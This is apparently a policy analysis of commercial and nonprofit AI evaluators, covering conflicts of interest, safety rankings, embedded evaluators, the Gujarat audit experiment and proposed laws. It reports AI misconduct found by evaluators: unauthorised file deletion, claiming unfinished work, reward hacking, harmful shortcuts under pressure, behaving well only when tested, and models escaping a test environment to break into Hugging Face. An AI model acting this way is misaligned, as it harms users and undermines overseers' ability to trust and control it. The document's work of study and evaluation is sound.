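The prospect of a future job may matter more than old shares. Developers hire from evaluators, and an employee who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. It discusses safety and security audits, but people who rank models have the same motive. There appears to be no public case of an evaluator's employee changing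 a result to protect shares or win a job, but evaluators rarely publish what their staff own, so outsiders would struggle to find one.

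## Selling comparisons of model safety

The market supports capability rankings because a better model is worth more to the customer who buys it. This incentive is weaker for safety when the harm falls on someone else. If a model deletes its user's files, the user bears the loss and will look for a model that does this less often. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the developer's other customers lose nothing, so they have little reason to pay for a ranking that covers such cases.

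Suppose a company would save $5,000 a year by choosing model A over model B, but using A has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, twice the saving. Unless a court makes the company pay for the harm, it will buy model A, even if a ranking puts model B first for safety. B's developer would therefore gain nothing by paying for such a ranking.

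Businesses pay for protection against harms they would suffer themselves. Gray Swan, a security firm that two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, sells a filter that blocks harmful answers and software that attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan (2026) reported more than 20 customers, including model developers and other large companies.

### Why developers might avoid the test

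A developer that ranks fifth for coding loses some sales, while one that ranks last for safety may also face lawsuits, political hearings or new rules. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million, a good published result earns the developer $3 million and a bad one loses it $20 million. If the evaluator publishes whatever it finds, the test is worth buying only if the chance of a good result is above 91 percent. If the developer can withhold a bad result, a chance of just over 33 percent is enough.

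A bad safety result can also hurt a developer that keeps it secret, because a court might later treat it as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. If the expected cost of this risk is $2 million, the developer needs a 60 percent chance of a good result to justify buying the test, even when it can withhold a bad one. Private safety tests are therefore harder to sell than private capability tests, at least to developers that doubt their models.

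Developers still buy safety tests. Gray Swan's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, and 11 system cards (the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks) mention its work. Safety testing also has diagnostic value, because a developer can fix a weakness found before release more cheaply than it can deal with an accident.

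### Access that only the developer can grant

An evaluator can rank released models for coding with an ordinary paid account. That account is not enough to find out whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon, because filters block such requests and the evaluator learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Filters can make it harder for an outside firm using ordinary accounts to tell how a model itself behaves, but developers can relax them for testers. Anthropic and OpenAI did this temporarily when they tested each other's models in 2025, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its o3 model to help with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorism.

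Evaluators also need access before release, when a bad result can still delay the model. Developers give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often have to share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send, so they run out of time before finishing a large test.

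OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to test Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* compared this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already narrowed its test to fit the shorter period.

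A commercial evaluator that wants to publish safety rankings without asking for such favours has to measure behaviour that shows up in the released product, as Arena has done.

### Arena's Alignment Index

In October 2026, on the day it announced its $200 million funding round, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking of how well models act as people intend. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions in which an agent worked on a real task for one of its visitors. Cadena 3 lists three types of failure that the ranking covers:

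- unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission;
- false attribution, which presumably means crediting a person or source with something they did not say or do;
- deceptive completion, in which the agent claims to have finished work that it did not do.

Arena found that newer generations of models were better aligned than older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, but Arena warned that even the best models sometimes failed in important ways, such as claiming to have made checks they had not.

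The sessions come from Agent Mode, a part of Arena's website where visitors give models whole jobs, such as writing a program or analysing a company's finances. Arena (2026) reports that, for its main agent leaderboard, it picks the model for each session at random. If visitors chose their own models, one that careful programmers preferred might look safer than one that beginners used. The Alignment Index probably relies on the same random choice.

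Unlike most safety tests, this method uses real tasks, such as fixing a stranger's spreadsheet, which give agents fewer signs that they are being tested. This matters because models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave well only when they detect one.

Ninety thousand sessions, an average of about 3,300 per model, are enough to compare common failures but not rare ones. If one model fails in 5 percent of its sessions and another in 6 percent, chance alone would typically move the gap between them by about 0.6 points, so the difference would be barely detectable in the index. A disaster that happens once in 100,000 sessions would probably appear at most once or twice among all 27 models, too rarely to affect their order meaningfully.

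The ranking also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. At ten minutes each, people would need 15,000 hours to read 90,000 sessions, so a language model has to do most of the judging while people review a sample. A week before launching the index, Arena reported that language models judging answers preferred their own 70 percent more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's answers 30 percent of the time, the model would choose them 51 percent of the time. Deciding whether an agent deleted a file without permission depends less on taste than choosing the better of two answers, so the bias is probably smaller in the index.

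Even a perfect judge would leave out harms to people outside the session. A visitor who got an agent to write a convincing fraudulent email would have no complaint about unauthorised actions or false claims. The index therefore mainly measures the kind of safety that customers are willing to pay for.

### Who pays Arena and who came first

OpenAI models took the first five places in Arena's preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Arena has named OpenAI among the developers that use its evaluations, but neither fact shows that Arena favoured it. Arena also works with Google and xAI, so it would have the same reason to favour them, and OpenAI's agents may simply behave best.

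Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), published on 22 November, ranked Anthropic's models in the first three places and OpenAI's best model sixth. This is only modest evidence of fairness, because a firm that wanted to please OpenAI would not have to put it first in every ranking. Better evidence would come from letting outsiders read a sample of the sessions and judge them again.

Other evaluators' safety rankings give a rough check on Arena's. Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a similar benchmark, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

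| | Arena's Alignment Index | Gray Swan's reward-hacking test | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of evaluator | Commercial | Commercial | Nonprofit |
| What it observes | Agents doing visitors' real tasks | 25 scenarios | Shortcuts that agents take to complete tasks |
| Best result | OpenAI models in the first five places | GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating rate of 0.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, cheating rate of 11% |
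| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sixth | 4.1% | First |
| Grok | Grok 4.7 among the highest scores | Grok 4.7, 50.9% | 78% |

Grok cheats often in both cheating tests, but Arena ranks Grok 4.7 among the best-behaved models. This may be because ordinary visitors' tasks rarely give an agent a chance to cheat, whereas the other evaluators create such chances on purpose. CheatBench ranks Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 second, with a cheating rate of 39 percent, so OpenAI's models came third at best. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise first place for safety by choosing the right ranking, even if every evaluator were honest.

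### Gray Swan and Scale AI as safety rankers

Gray Swan has several interests in its own results. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own language models. But the tracker gave Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the worst score for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page the model is reading. Two Google models did best. iAfrica reported these results in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, along with Gray Swan's statement that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

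Gray Swan also sells protection against prompt injection, so it gains if businesses believe that models are vulnerable. This gives it a motive to be harsh, whereas most conflicts of interest in this market encourage leniency. It could allow attackers more attempts, which would make models look worse without falsifying anything. Attackers succeeded against the Nvidia model 94.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, and against the best Google model 2.3 percent of the time. If the attempts were independent, attackers given 100 attempts would succeed against the Google model about 14 percent of the time.

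The level of pressure in a test has a similar effect. Scale AI, the University of Maryland and others built PropensityBench, which gives an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works. Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, reported that models chose the harmful shortcut 18.6 percent of the time without pressure and 46.9 percent under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, 2.2 percent, but its rate rose to 10.5 percent under maximum pressure and to 40.3 percent when the researchers also gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent, slightly above the small open model Qwen 3 8B at 75.2 percent.

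Scale was willing to publish embarrassing safety results for OpenAI and Google, which had both been its customers. But by November 2025 OpenAI was phasing Scale out and Google had reportedly planned to leave, so Scale had little of their business left to protect. Meta, which owned 49 percent of Scale, also competed with both. The results suggest that commercial firms can find safety problems, but they are weaker evidence that these firms will publish problems in a valued customer's model.

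### METR and donor money

METR tests whether models could act dangerously on their own, and donors pay for most of its work. In 2024 The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND, according to RAND (2024). The joint project was to develop tests that every leading developer could use and to test each new generation of models before release.

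In August 2026 OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help investigate how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for this review, so OpenAI could not threaten to withhold a fee if it disliked the findings.

METR still depends on developers in other ways. It disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its access to products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees. It also disclosed that it shares an office building with some developers' staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy meant to balance the skills a project needs against possible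 bias.

Refusing fees removes one source of pressure but not the problem of access, which affects nonprofits and companies alike. Personal ties are also hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met the people they assess.

### Whether nonprofits can match commercial evaluators

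Nonprofit evaluators sometimes raise more money than commercial ones. The nonprofit METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026). Vals AI and Gray Swan each raised less in their main funding rounds that year.

| Evaluator | Type | Recent funding | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | About $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) | Fewer than 50 full-time staff |
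| Vals AI | Commercial | $40 million round (August 2026) | About 30 staff, up from eight at the start of the year |
| Gray Swan | Commercial | $40 million round at a $200 million valuation (May 2026) | More than 20 customers |
| Arena | Commercial | $200 million round at a $3.1 billion valuation (October 2026) | Run rate above $100 million (June 2026) |

In its tax filing for 2024, METR reported $13.6 million in contributions. Comparing this with the $71 million in new commitments exaggerates its growth, because donors may pay the commitments over several years.

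Arena is much larger than the others and makes most of its money from services other than safety rankings, so it can pay for safety research out of its other income, much as private evaluations pay for free leaderboards. Arena could also drop the research if it annoyed customers or stopped attracting attention, while a nonprofit that donors fund to test for danger has no other business to protect.

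Safety tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the commercial evaluator EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his firm to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on the test. The test would also lose its value as software makers fixed the flaws.

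### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, instead of receiving a nearly finished model a few days before release. They can examine a model during training and internal testing. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model could already do harm at those stages.

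Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing "the importance and urgency of this work", but said that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments.

Accenture also has an agreement with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in businesses, so it earns money from Anthropic's commercial success while assessing Anthropic's safety. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this potential conflict, and Anthropic did not respond to its questions. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position with Enron. Accenture is far larger than METR or Vals AI, so it depends less on any one customer, but the staff who manage the Anthropic account may care a great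 deal about keeping it.

Anthropic said it was talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to try parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. At that point it had not said who would pay the assessors, what they would see or what they could publish.

Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. An evaluator that has full access but can publish only what the developer approves may improve the developer's safety, but outsiders can't conclude anything when it publishes nothing.

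A dispute at OpenAI suggests that staff may hesitate to talk even to approved evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the case shows that contracts for embedded evaluation need to state what employees may tell the evaluator.

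Embedding also makes comparison harder. An evaluator that knows Anthropic's training methods in detail can judge whether the company's safeguards work, but it can rank Anthropic against OpenAI only if it has similar access to both. Each developer would then have to trust it with secrets valuable to the other. Embedded evaluators are therefore more likely to produce a separate report on each developer than a ranking, unless several evaluators agree on common tests.

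### When the test itself causes harm

A bad safety test can injure people who had nothing to do with it, a more serious harm than the misleading score a bad capability test produces. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during safety testing. To find out whether a model can attack real computer systems, an evaluator has to give it tools and a reason to use them while keeping it away from systems outside the test. Chan told Axios that tighter containment helps but cannot fully solve the problem when the model is smarter than the people who built the containment.

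Customers cannot easily judge a commercial evaluator's competence. A developer can see its price and delivery date, but not necessarily how well it isolates its tests. If evaluators compete mainly on price and speed, careful ones will lose work to careless ones until something goes wrong. Short testing periods make this worse, because securing the test environment leaves less time for testing.

Liability encourages an evaluator to take care only up to the amount it can pay in damages. Suppose a firm with $40 million runs tests that have a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of damage to outsiders, and a safer environment costing $1 million would remove the risk. The safer environment is worth buying because it prevents an expected $5 million of damage. But the firm can lose at most $40 million, so its own expected loss is only $0.4 million, and it would save money by taking the risk.

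The same problem applies to any small organisation that tests hacking ability, including commercial security evaluators such as Irregular and nonprofits such as METR. A contract could make the developer, which has more money, responsible for damage during a test, giving it a reason to inspect the evaluator's precautions. Insurance could also encourage precautions if insurers charged careless evaluators more, though they would have few past accidents to base prices on.

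### Should safety evaluators make a profit?

Critics of for-profit evaluation argue that lenient evaluators will win clients. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that even an evaluator that a developer does not pay directly may wonder whether it will lose business after an unfavourable report.

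The theory of lenient raters gives more reason to expect lenient ratings of safety than of capability, because users are less likely to expose mistakes about safety. If an evaluator wrongly certified that a model could not help someone make a weapon, the error might stay hidden until someone built the weapon.

The case for commercial evaluators is that they grow quickly and learn from customers. Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in 2026, although it mainly tests professional skills. Gray Swan runs contests in which about 15,000 security specialists try to break models, and it uses their attacks to train its own attacking software. If the software misses a weakness and criminals find it, a business customer will complain or leave, so Gray Swan gets better feedback than most academic researchers. METR's fundraising suggests that evaluators funded by donors can also grow quickly, but donors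 cannot tell METR as quickly as customers could whether its tests predicted real accidents.

Customer feedback works best for frequent, visible harms, such as stolen data and deleted files, so commercial firms have an advantage in testing for prompt injection and the failures in Arena's index. They have much less of an advantage in testing for rare disasters, because no customer complains until it is too late and buyers might not pay for a good test anyway.

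The policy writer Anton Leicht wants technical testing kept apart from campaigning for mandatory tests. An evaluator that campaigns for mandatory tests would profit from them, whether or not it is a company, because developers would have to hire someone to run them. Opponents could then dismiss an alarming result as advertising. A developer might also give less access to an organisation that was lobbying to regulate it.

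The argument against separation is that evaluators know best which tests are possible and how little time developers allow for them, and that if they stayed silent, lawmakers would hear mainly from developers. But evaluators can publish facts about their working conditions without backing a bill, as SecureBio did when it disclosed how many days it had been given, and others can use those facts to argue for a law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because developers now "have all the bargaining power".

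## Rules that stop developers choosing their own evaluator

A law requiring developers to hire outside evaluators would bring the evaluators more work without making them more independent, because each developer could still pick the firm it expected to be lenient. The table lists the main proposed rules from weakest to strongest and shows how each one affects the three biases that payment can cause.

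| Rule | Shading a customer's result | Ratings shopping | Tests that suit customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees and ties | Remains, but readers can be wary | Readers can allow for it if they know how many tests a developer bought | Remains, but readers can be wary |
| Limits on other services and job moves | Evaluators have less to gain | Remains | Weaker |
| Accreditation | Riskier for evaluators | Remains, among accredited firms | Weaker if the accreditor reviews the tests |
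| Assignment of evaluators, with payment from a common fund | Evaluators have little to gain | Ends, for the tests the fund covers | Evaluators may try to suit the fund instead |

### Disclosure

A bank choosing a model might give less weight to a ranking if it knew that the top model's developer supplied 30 percent of the evaluator's revenue, but it would not know how many points to deduct. If two models tied at 53 and only one developer was a customer, the bank could not tell from the evaluator's accounts whether an unbiased score for the customer's model would be 53 or 51.

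Disclosure works better against ratings shopping, provided that the evaluator publishes how many tests each developer bought. A total fee would reveal little.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard whose 20-day guideline SecureBio's test of Astra missed, sets minimum working conditions for evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Evaluators must be able to put any question to the model and have enough time and computing power to explore what they find. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results, and be open about their methods. A reader who learns that a developer edited the report or cut the test short can then discount it.

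Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. A developer that fears a bad result can therefore invite nobody. The standard also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition without knowing that the developer had commissioned four other evaluations and withheld the results.

### Other services and job moves

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would bar evaluators from selling developers advice on fixing faults found in the evaluation. They also endorse a recommendation from Conrad Stosz and colleagues, who drew up AEF-1, that people should not evaluate a developer if they or an immediate relative own its shares.

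A strict ban on other services would hurt commercial evaluators much more than it hurt accountants. An accounting firm that gives up consulting still earns its audit fee, but developers pay nothing for a place on a public leaderboard. Private tests, launch support and preference data all count as other services, so the ban would end all payments from developers. Design Arena would lose almost all its income, while Artificial Analysis might survive on subscriptions. A narrower ban on launch support would stop evaluators helping to advertise the models they rank, but would not affect Arena's main source of revenue.

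Brundage and colleagues' proposed waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors have already met resistance in California. An earlier draft of AB 1405, a law on AI auditors that the governor signed in September 2026, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore open job talks within days of finishing. However, the law also forbids auditors to work with impaired independence, and the state could decide that hoping for a job during the audit impairs it.

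Koivula and Tlaie would make evaluators switch developers after a set period. Rotation weakens a customer's threat to leave. In the earlier example, losing a customer that supplied 10 percent of the evaluator's profit cost $10 million, of which $9 million came from later years. If the evaluator had to give up the customer next year anyway, refusing a favour would cost only $1 million, less than the $4.5 million expected cost of cheating. However, a lenient evaluator would still attract developers that had to replace their own evaluators.

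### Accreditation

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of AI developers, with different tiers and specialities. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They take as their model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work from the programme.

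Kalkar and colleagues describe how such oversight might work. The overseer would review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion was poorly supported would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments. Certifying bodies could also secretly add test cases with known answers to evaluators' ordinary work.

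An accredited evaluator has more to lose by cheating, but only if someone is likely to catch it. The Indian state of Gujarat had demanding rules for its pollution auditors, but the auditors still misreported on a large scale.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit annual environmental audits. The regulator certified audit teams, recertified them every two years and could decertify any auditor that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or $480, for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly, so presumably many auditors never took all the measurements.

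Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
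- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

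Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that auditors found 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, while back-checks found 59 percent.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent and underreporting of pollution by nearly 70 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

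Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Honest audits reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

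The regulator kept part of the new system. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced most of them together and had too few plants to test each alone. They offer some weaker evidence about two of the changes.

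Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, with no such jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the pay made auditors more accurate. This is plausible, but at about the same time auditors also learned how their first-year readings had scored and received a new allocation of plants, and either could explain part of the jump.

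Near the end of the experiment, the researchers back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. Auditors who had recently had a client checked this way then reported more accurately under the old rules, probably because they realised that someone might check them. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment. Reports improved from the first season, before accuracy pay existed, so the improvement came from assignment, central payment, back-checks and the higher fee together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weak without the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have attracted customers despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could have added a bribe to the auditor's flat fee. Randomly assigned auditors could not have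 taken proper samples for 24,000 rupees.

Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy for language models. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of exposure gave cheating an expected cost of $4.5 million. If back-checks covered 20 percent of results and always caught false ones, the expected cost would be $18 million. But although a second visit can approximate the correct value of a pollution reading, no back-check can show that an evaluator chose the wrong benchmark.

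### A common fund for AI evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues propose a permanent system for assigning independent verification organizations, bodies that a government recognises as qualified to check AI systems against set criteria. Developers would have to pay into a fund, and their fees would rise with the number and complexity of their models. Businesses that build AI into their own products would contribute later. One body would decide which evaluators qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

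Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee would reject plans that fell short on method, security or expertise, and compare prices only among the rest. Its members would serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest. If several evaluators qualified, they could take turns. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement.

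The administrator would pay in stages, such as after the evaluator collected its data and after it delivered its report. It would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since rewarding faults might encourage evaluators to exaggerate. The administrator would not see the findings. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

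The proposal borrows from several existing arrangements. Listed companies pay a compulsory fee to support the PCAOB. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US government's review of their products since 1992. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and can appoint the reviewer itself. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that began with $130 million. But the board depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

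These examples show that an authority can make an industry pay for its own oversight, but they are weaker precedents for assigning evaluators to developers. The PCAOB's fees fund its oversight of auditors, while listed companies still hire their own auditors. Gujarat is a closer precedent because a central body there chose and paid competing private firms.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a similar but voluntary fund in 2025. They suggested that each leading developer contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. A voluntary fund would be easier to start, but a developer could leave after a bad report and go back to choosing its own evaluator.

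### What the law requires

No American law has yet created such a fund. The table gives the main measures, with their status in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers | Rule on the evaluator's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Nothing compulsory | Fees must not depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory for AI auditors from January 2029 | Nothing compulsory | No conflicting interests; no job talks during the audit |
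| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, for the largest developers | Auditor must be "financially independent" |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Assessment of catastrophic risk every six months, for the largest developers | The Department of Commerce would license evaluators |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary promises | No binding rule |

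SB 813 lets a state agency recognise IVOs and lets the company under assessment pay them "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the fee nor its size depends on the result (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). This removes the most direct reason to inflate a rating, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient IVO next time.

Developers may have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Under SB 813, a completed audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, so a favourable audit could save a developer money in court.

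Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory and requiring auditors to be financially independent. That requirement could forbid only owning shares in developers, in which case auditors could still depend on developers' fees. If it also covers dependence on fees, developers may need to pay auditors through something like a common fund.

A separate federal draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so careless work would cost them less. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, possibly including Illinois's.

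President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues think it endorses the existing system, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

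These measures mostly concern safety, and the strictest cover only catastrophic risk, so commercial rankings of quality are largely outside them. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither Arena's leaderboard nor Artificial Analysis's index assesses such controls. An evaluator that wanted to become an IVO might have to manage conflicts created by its other business, but one that only ranks models could carry on as before.

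### Objections to a common fund

A fund gives one administrator the choice of evaluators, so developers have a strong reason to influence that administrator or the body that decides which evaluators qualify. California has already given developers a formal role, since the working groups that advise on SB 813's criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but they could favour criteria that their employers easily meet. Evaluators would also want to please the administrator. If it answered to a government that wanted AI companies to grow quickly, evaluators might learn that alarming reports led to less work.

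Proper evaluations also cost more than lenient ones. The flat fee in Gujarat was almost twice the old price, though audits at the old price were often not fully carried out. A compulsory fee could be a serious burden for a small developer, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale. They argue that developers should bear the cost rather than users, but a fund cannot stop developers from raising their prices.

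The objection that these rules discourage innovation is harder to answer. If ten evaluators take turns at 20 assignments a year, each gets two, even one that spends $1 million on a better test. Arena, by contrast, grew by building something that developers wanted to buy. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving more work to evaluators with good track records and funding new methods through open grants. Both would help, but a committee may be slower than customers to recognise a useful new test, though customers may prefer a test because it flatters them.

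The most immediate problem is the shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers needed. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They also want to approve evaluators only for particular kinds of work, which is sensible but shrinks the pool further. If five firms qualified and only two could test a model's hacking ability, a developer would know it would face one of those two and could cultivate both or hire their best staff.

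Assignment will therefore probably work best for common tests that many firms can do. Oversight of rare and difficult tests may have to rely more on back-checks and rules on job moves until there are more evaluators.

### Do these rules suit quality rankings?

A compulsory fund is hard to justify for quality rankings, because a misleading coding score mainly hurts customers, who can try the model themselves. Public leaderboards also don't need assigned evaluators, because any evaluator can test a released model without asking its developer.

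Disclosure would do more good than rules that stop developers choosing their own evaluator. Evaluators could publish the number of variants each developer tested before release and the share of their own income that came from their largest customers.

Evaluators could also pay for back-checks of their public scores, which would be cheap. A full run of Artificial Analysis's September index cost at least $9,200 for Claude Fable 5.1. Repeating it for four models out of 20 would cost about $37,000 if each cost that much. For Arena, a checker could recompute the ratings from the original votes and check whether private votes still counted. Letting evaluators choose their own checkers would recreate the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators, so several evaluators could pay into a small fund that assigned checkers at random.

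These rules would not stop evaluators from designing tests that suit their customers. Buyers can partly protect themselves by checking rankings from firms with different customers, including at least one that earns its money mainly from users.

### Advertising law

Developers quote rankings in their advertising, where the law already restricts misleading claims. In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor whose advertising misrepresents either company's products. If the advertisement claims that tests prove a product is better, the company suing can win by showing that the tests do not prove this. European Union rules require comparative advertising to compare objectively features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative.

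A developer that compared its score on an old version of an index with a rival's score on a harder new version would have little defence. A developer that truthfully advertises first place in the only ranking it leads is harder to challenge, because an American court would normally want evidence, such as a survey, that the claim misled buyers. In Europe, comparisons must be verifiable, and a score on a secret benchmark might not be.

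Rival developers have the money and expertise to bring these cases, but most also advertise their best rankings and could face the same complaint in return. Lawsuits are also slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading developers, so both models would probably be obsolete before a trial began.

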